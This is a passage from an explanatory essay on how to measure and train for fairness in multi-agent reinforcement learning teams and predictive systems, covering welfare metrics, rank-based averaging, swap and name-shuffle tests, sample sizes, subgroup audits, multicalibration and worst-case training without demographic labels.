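Jaques and colleagues also tried multiplying the total by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If one of five agents gets nothing and the others get equal shares, the coefficient is 0.2, so the team's score is 80 per cent of its total. Giving one agent nothing still improves the score if it raises the total by more than a quarter. In a team of fifty, the coefficient is only 0.02, so a rise of just over 2 per cent is enough.

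In experiments with Cleanup, each agent was rewarded for its own apples plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. Across the settings tested, no team with a total above 20 had a positive return for every member.

### Averaging over runs can hide the victim

Suppose a researcher trains a team of five agents five times. In each run a different agent gets 0 and the others get 10.

| How the researcher averages the five runs | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
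|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agent, from A to E | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| By rank within each run, poorest first | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first row looks perfectly equal even though one member of every team got nothing. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by ranking the agents within each run before averaging across runs. They rank agents by their averages over many episodes, so a team whose members take turns at the unrewarded job doesn't seem to have a member who is always worst off.

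Ranking agents by payoff also introduces a bias, because one of them comes last even when the differences are due to chance. If five agents each have an expected payoff of 8, with a standard deviation of 2 from chance, the lowest payoff will average about 5.7 and the highest about 10.3. One way to check is to rank the agents on half of a run's episodes and compare their payoffs in the other half. If the ranking was luck, the agent that came last will average about 8 in the other half.

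### What payoffs and welfare scores miss

A full list of payoffs can still miss a problem if nobody records how much work each agent did. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) describes three predators chasing one prey, each losing reward in proportion to its distance from the prey. One predator can trail behind for much of the chase and rejoin it near the end. The three payoffs may then be close enough that a measure of evenness looks normal, even though that predator took little part in the capture.

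Payoffs can also hide how agents got them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents that learned only from their own rewards found ways to keep others away from a shared resource. Inequality was more likely where natural boundaries made it easy to exclude others. The researchers could not have detected these changes from the reward curves alone. They used separate measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

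The lowest individual payoff reveals a neglected member in a team of any size, but it doesn't show whether one member was neglected or nine were. It also doesn't show whether the other agents exploited that member or it broke down on its own.

Nash welfare depends on everyone's payoff, but it becomes less sensitive to any one member as the team grows, at least with the usual adjustment of adding 1 to each payoff. If everyone in a team gets 10 and one member then drops to 0, Nash welfare falls from 10 to 5.8 in a team of five, but only to 9.7 in a team of a hundred. If the other 99 members also gain half a point each, it rises to 10.2 instead. In a large team, both the total and Nash welfare can therefore go up while one member gets nothing.

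Equality scores can improve when everyone does worse. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested ways of making predictions from US census data fairer. One method sets a different decision threshold for each group to even out error rates. It often narrowed the gap between races or between sexes, but accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Publishing each group's accuracy before and after the change would reveal this loss, which the gap alone doesn't show.

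The choice of measure also affects which version of a model a developer keeps. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved copies, and the one with the highest total payoff may come from the point when one member was doing worst. Mohamed and colleagues arrived at different designs when they selected by total and by Nash welfare. A developer could set a minimum for the lowest payoff and choose the checkpoint with the highest total among those that meet it.

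The best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck, so Mohamed and colleagues retrained their chosen settings from scratch in eight runs that they had not used to make the choice. Using several measures also lets a developer report whichever looks best, unless the developer commits to a rule before seeing the results.

### Swapping agents, places and names

If C always ends up with one apple, the cause could be its starting place beside the river, its network or its identity label. Swapping one of these at a time between agents can show which it is. If A and C trade starting places and A now gets one apple, the place is responsible. If C still gets one, the cause is more likely to be its network or its label.

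The meaning of a swap test depends on what is swapped. *MAWAM* (2026), which presents a model for robots that handle objects together, distinguishes swapping everything that belongs to an agent, such as its camera views, role and actions, from swapping only its identity code. If the agents share a network, swapping everything should swap the outputs too, so passing that test is mostly evidence that the software works. Swapping only the code tests whether the code itself affects behaviour.

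Swaps are harder to interpret when each agent has its own network. A may never have started beside the river in training, so it could do badly there for lack of practice. A team can also pass every swap test and still leave one agent with nothing in each episode, if chance decides which one. Grupen and colleagues' measure has the same limit, because it measures only whether rewards depend on identity.

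The equivalent test for people changes a name. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models invented job applications, loan applications and medical summaries. Each came in six versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

A model's scores vary a little even when nothing changes, so the researchers needed to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. An early draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores with the difference between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that six equally treated groups would give a ratio of about 2.25, because the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the difference between two.

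The corrected test shuffles the names within each set of six and counts how often the shuffled data produce differences as large as the real ones. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, it found a consistent effect of names in four of the hiring comparisons. Names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four, but the effect was at most 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls. Names also signal class and familiarity, so the test can't isolate the effect of race.

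Shuffling also works for groups within a team. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes reshuffling the agents' group labels separately in each run, then combining the results. If five runs each give a result with a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance, each is weak evidence alone, but combining them with the standard formula gives a probability of about 1 per cent.

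### How many episodes are enough?

If a harm occurs in 2 per cent of episodes, the chance of not seeing it in n independent episodes is 0.98ⁿ. It takes at least 149 episodes to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

| Share of episodes with the harm | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of missing it in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than 0.01% |
| 2% | 149 | 13% |
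| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

Seeing the harm once doesn't establish how common it is. Estimating a 2 per cent rate to within about 1 percentage point takes roughly 750 episodes. Evaluators also have to check individual payoffs in each episode, because averaging can hide a harm that appears in the data.

Running more episodes with one trained team can't show what other training runs would have produced. Suppose one agent becomes a permanent cleaner in a tenth of all training runs. A researcher who trains eight teams has a 43 per cent chance of missing it, however many episodes each team plays, and would need to train 29 teams for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

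A targeted search can find rare failures faster than random testing. Wang and Xie start with random episodes from a trained team and use a second model to predict which are likely to be unfair. They also favour episodes in which the agents were nearly indifferent between several actions, because a small change there can alter the outcome. The search combines and modifies the most promising episodes, runs the new versions, and repeats. When limited to 18,000 episodes, the search found on average more than three times as many unfair ones as the best of four other methods.

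Such a search finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen in normal use. The method also evaluates each episode separately, so a team whose members take turns at an unrewarded job could fail repeatedly even if they all end up equal.

### Looking for groups that nobody listed

All these checks are harder to apply to people, because a developer has to decide which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which comparing races and sexes separately misses an extreme case. Half the population is Black and half white, and half of each group are women. A system that accepts every Black man and every white woman, but no Black women or white men, accepts 50 per cent of each race and each sex.

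Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. A system that makes mistakes also can't treat every conceivable group equally, because the people it gets wrong always form a group that it treats badly. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule can describe.

Researchers find groups that a system treats differently by training a model to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone, such as race and sex. If the model does better than always guessing the more common decision, its rule identifies such a group. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find these groups, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

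The same search can help train a fairer system. An "auditor" finds the group with the worst violation, a "learner" adjusts the system to reduce it, and the two repeat this many times. In one test, the systems predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates, and the auditor could use 18 attributes, mostly about race. The resulting systems were much fairer across these groups and still did better than always predicting low crime. These results come from the training data, so they don't show how well the fairness would carry over to new communities.

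The audit can still miss unfair treatment of small groups, because it multiplies the gap in treatment by the group's share of the population. In the example with race and sex, the score for Black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population and whose members are never accepted scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same as a group that makes up 20 per cent and has an acceptance rate 5 points below average.

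*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) deals with a similar problem by also reporting the worst group after dividing by group size. But small groups then produce large gaps by chance. If a system is 80 per cent accurate for each of ten groups, the gap between the best and worst results will average about 25 percentage points when an auditor tests 25 people from each group, and about 2.5 points when the auditor tests 2,500.

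Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual measures of differences between groups all overstate those differences for this reason. They propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling alone would produce. They also warn against dropping small groups, because this removes the noise but excludes people who may already be badly served.

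The worst-served group can change from one training run to the next. When Tomar trained the same kind of model twice with different random seeds, the worst-served combination of race and sex changed in 58 per cent of comparisons. An audit that identifies a worst-served group should therefore also report how often that group changes when the model is retrained.

Later work suggests that the problem Kearns and colleagues described is common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises a 2019 follow-up in which standard fairness methods often equalised results for each attribute separately but left large differences between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

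A related approach, multicalibration, requires a system's predictions to be correct on average within many overlapping groups. For example, among the people in each group who are given a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent should experience the outcome. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes multicalibration's limited use in industry partly to the need to list the groups, and presents a method that doesn't require this. A developer names only the features that matter, such as age and country, and the method repeatedly looks for combinations of them where the predictions are wrong and corrects those predictions.

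Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. In a comparison on more than 120 of them, it improved a standard measure of prediction error for 89 per cent. This is evidence that predictions improved overall, but it doesn't show that the worst-served users benefited. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee good treatment, since a system can correctly predict that a group will do badly and then withhold help from it. And the method can't correct errors for a group that the chosen features don't identify.

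### Training for the worst case without group labels

Developers often have no record of which groups their users belong to. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed how training a system to minimize average error can then drive a minority away. Users who get poor results are more likely to leave, so the next version learns from fewer people like them and serves them even worse.

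Groups that start out equal can become unequal. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. One became slightly smaller by chance, training then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared.

Their remedy trains the system on the users it serves worst, whoever they are. Each user has a loss, which measures how wrong the system was for them. The method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. With a threshold of 2, users with losses of 1, 3 and 5 count for 0, 1 and 9. If each group makes up at least a known share of users, the method gives an upper limit on every group's average loss. The formula for that limit multiplies a measure of the excess losses by about 6 if the smallest group could be as small as 20 per cent of users, but by about 69 if it could be as small as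 2 per cent, so the method guarantees little for very small groups.

The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. When tweets in African-American English were the minority, the method raised the typical satisfaction of people typing them from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share who would keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 per cent, with a slight drop for the other group. Paid participants copied tweets from one group or the other, and the researchers simulated the long-term effects from their answers.

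Without labels, the method can't tell a neglected minority from unusual or faulty data. Someone who deliberately submits bad examples can create a high-loss "group" that draws training away from real users. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

Many methods have followed. Some infer the missing labels from other information, and others learn which cases to emphasise. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of these methods, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that the worst-off group may consist mainly of misclassified cases, so helping it may do little for disadvantaged communities. The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns how to divide people into groups while training a separate model for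 each. Its guarantee depends on how closely the learned groups match the real ones, which a developer without labels cannot directly check. Collecting labels from a small sample of volunteers would allow a rough check, but people who distrust the system may be the least likely to volunteer.
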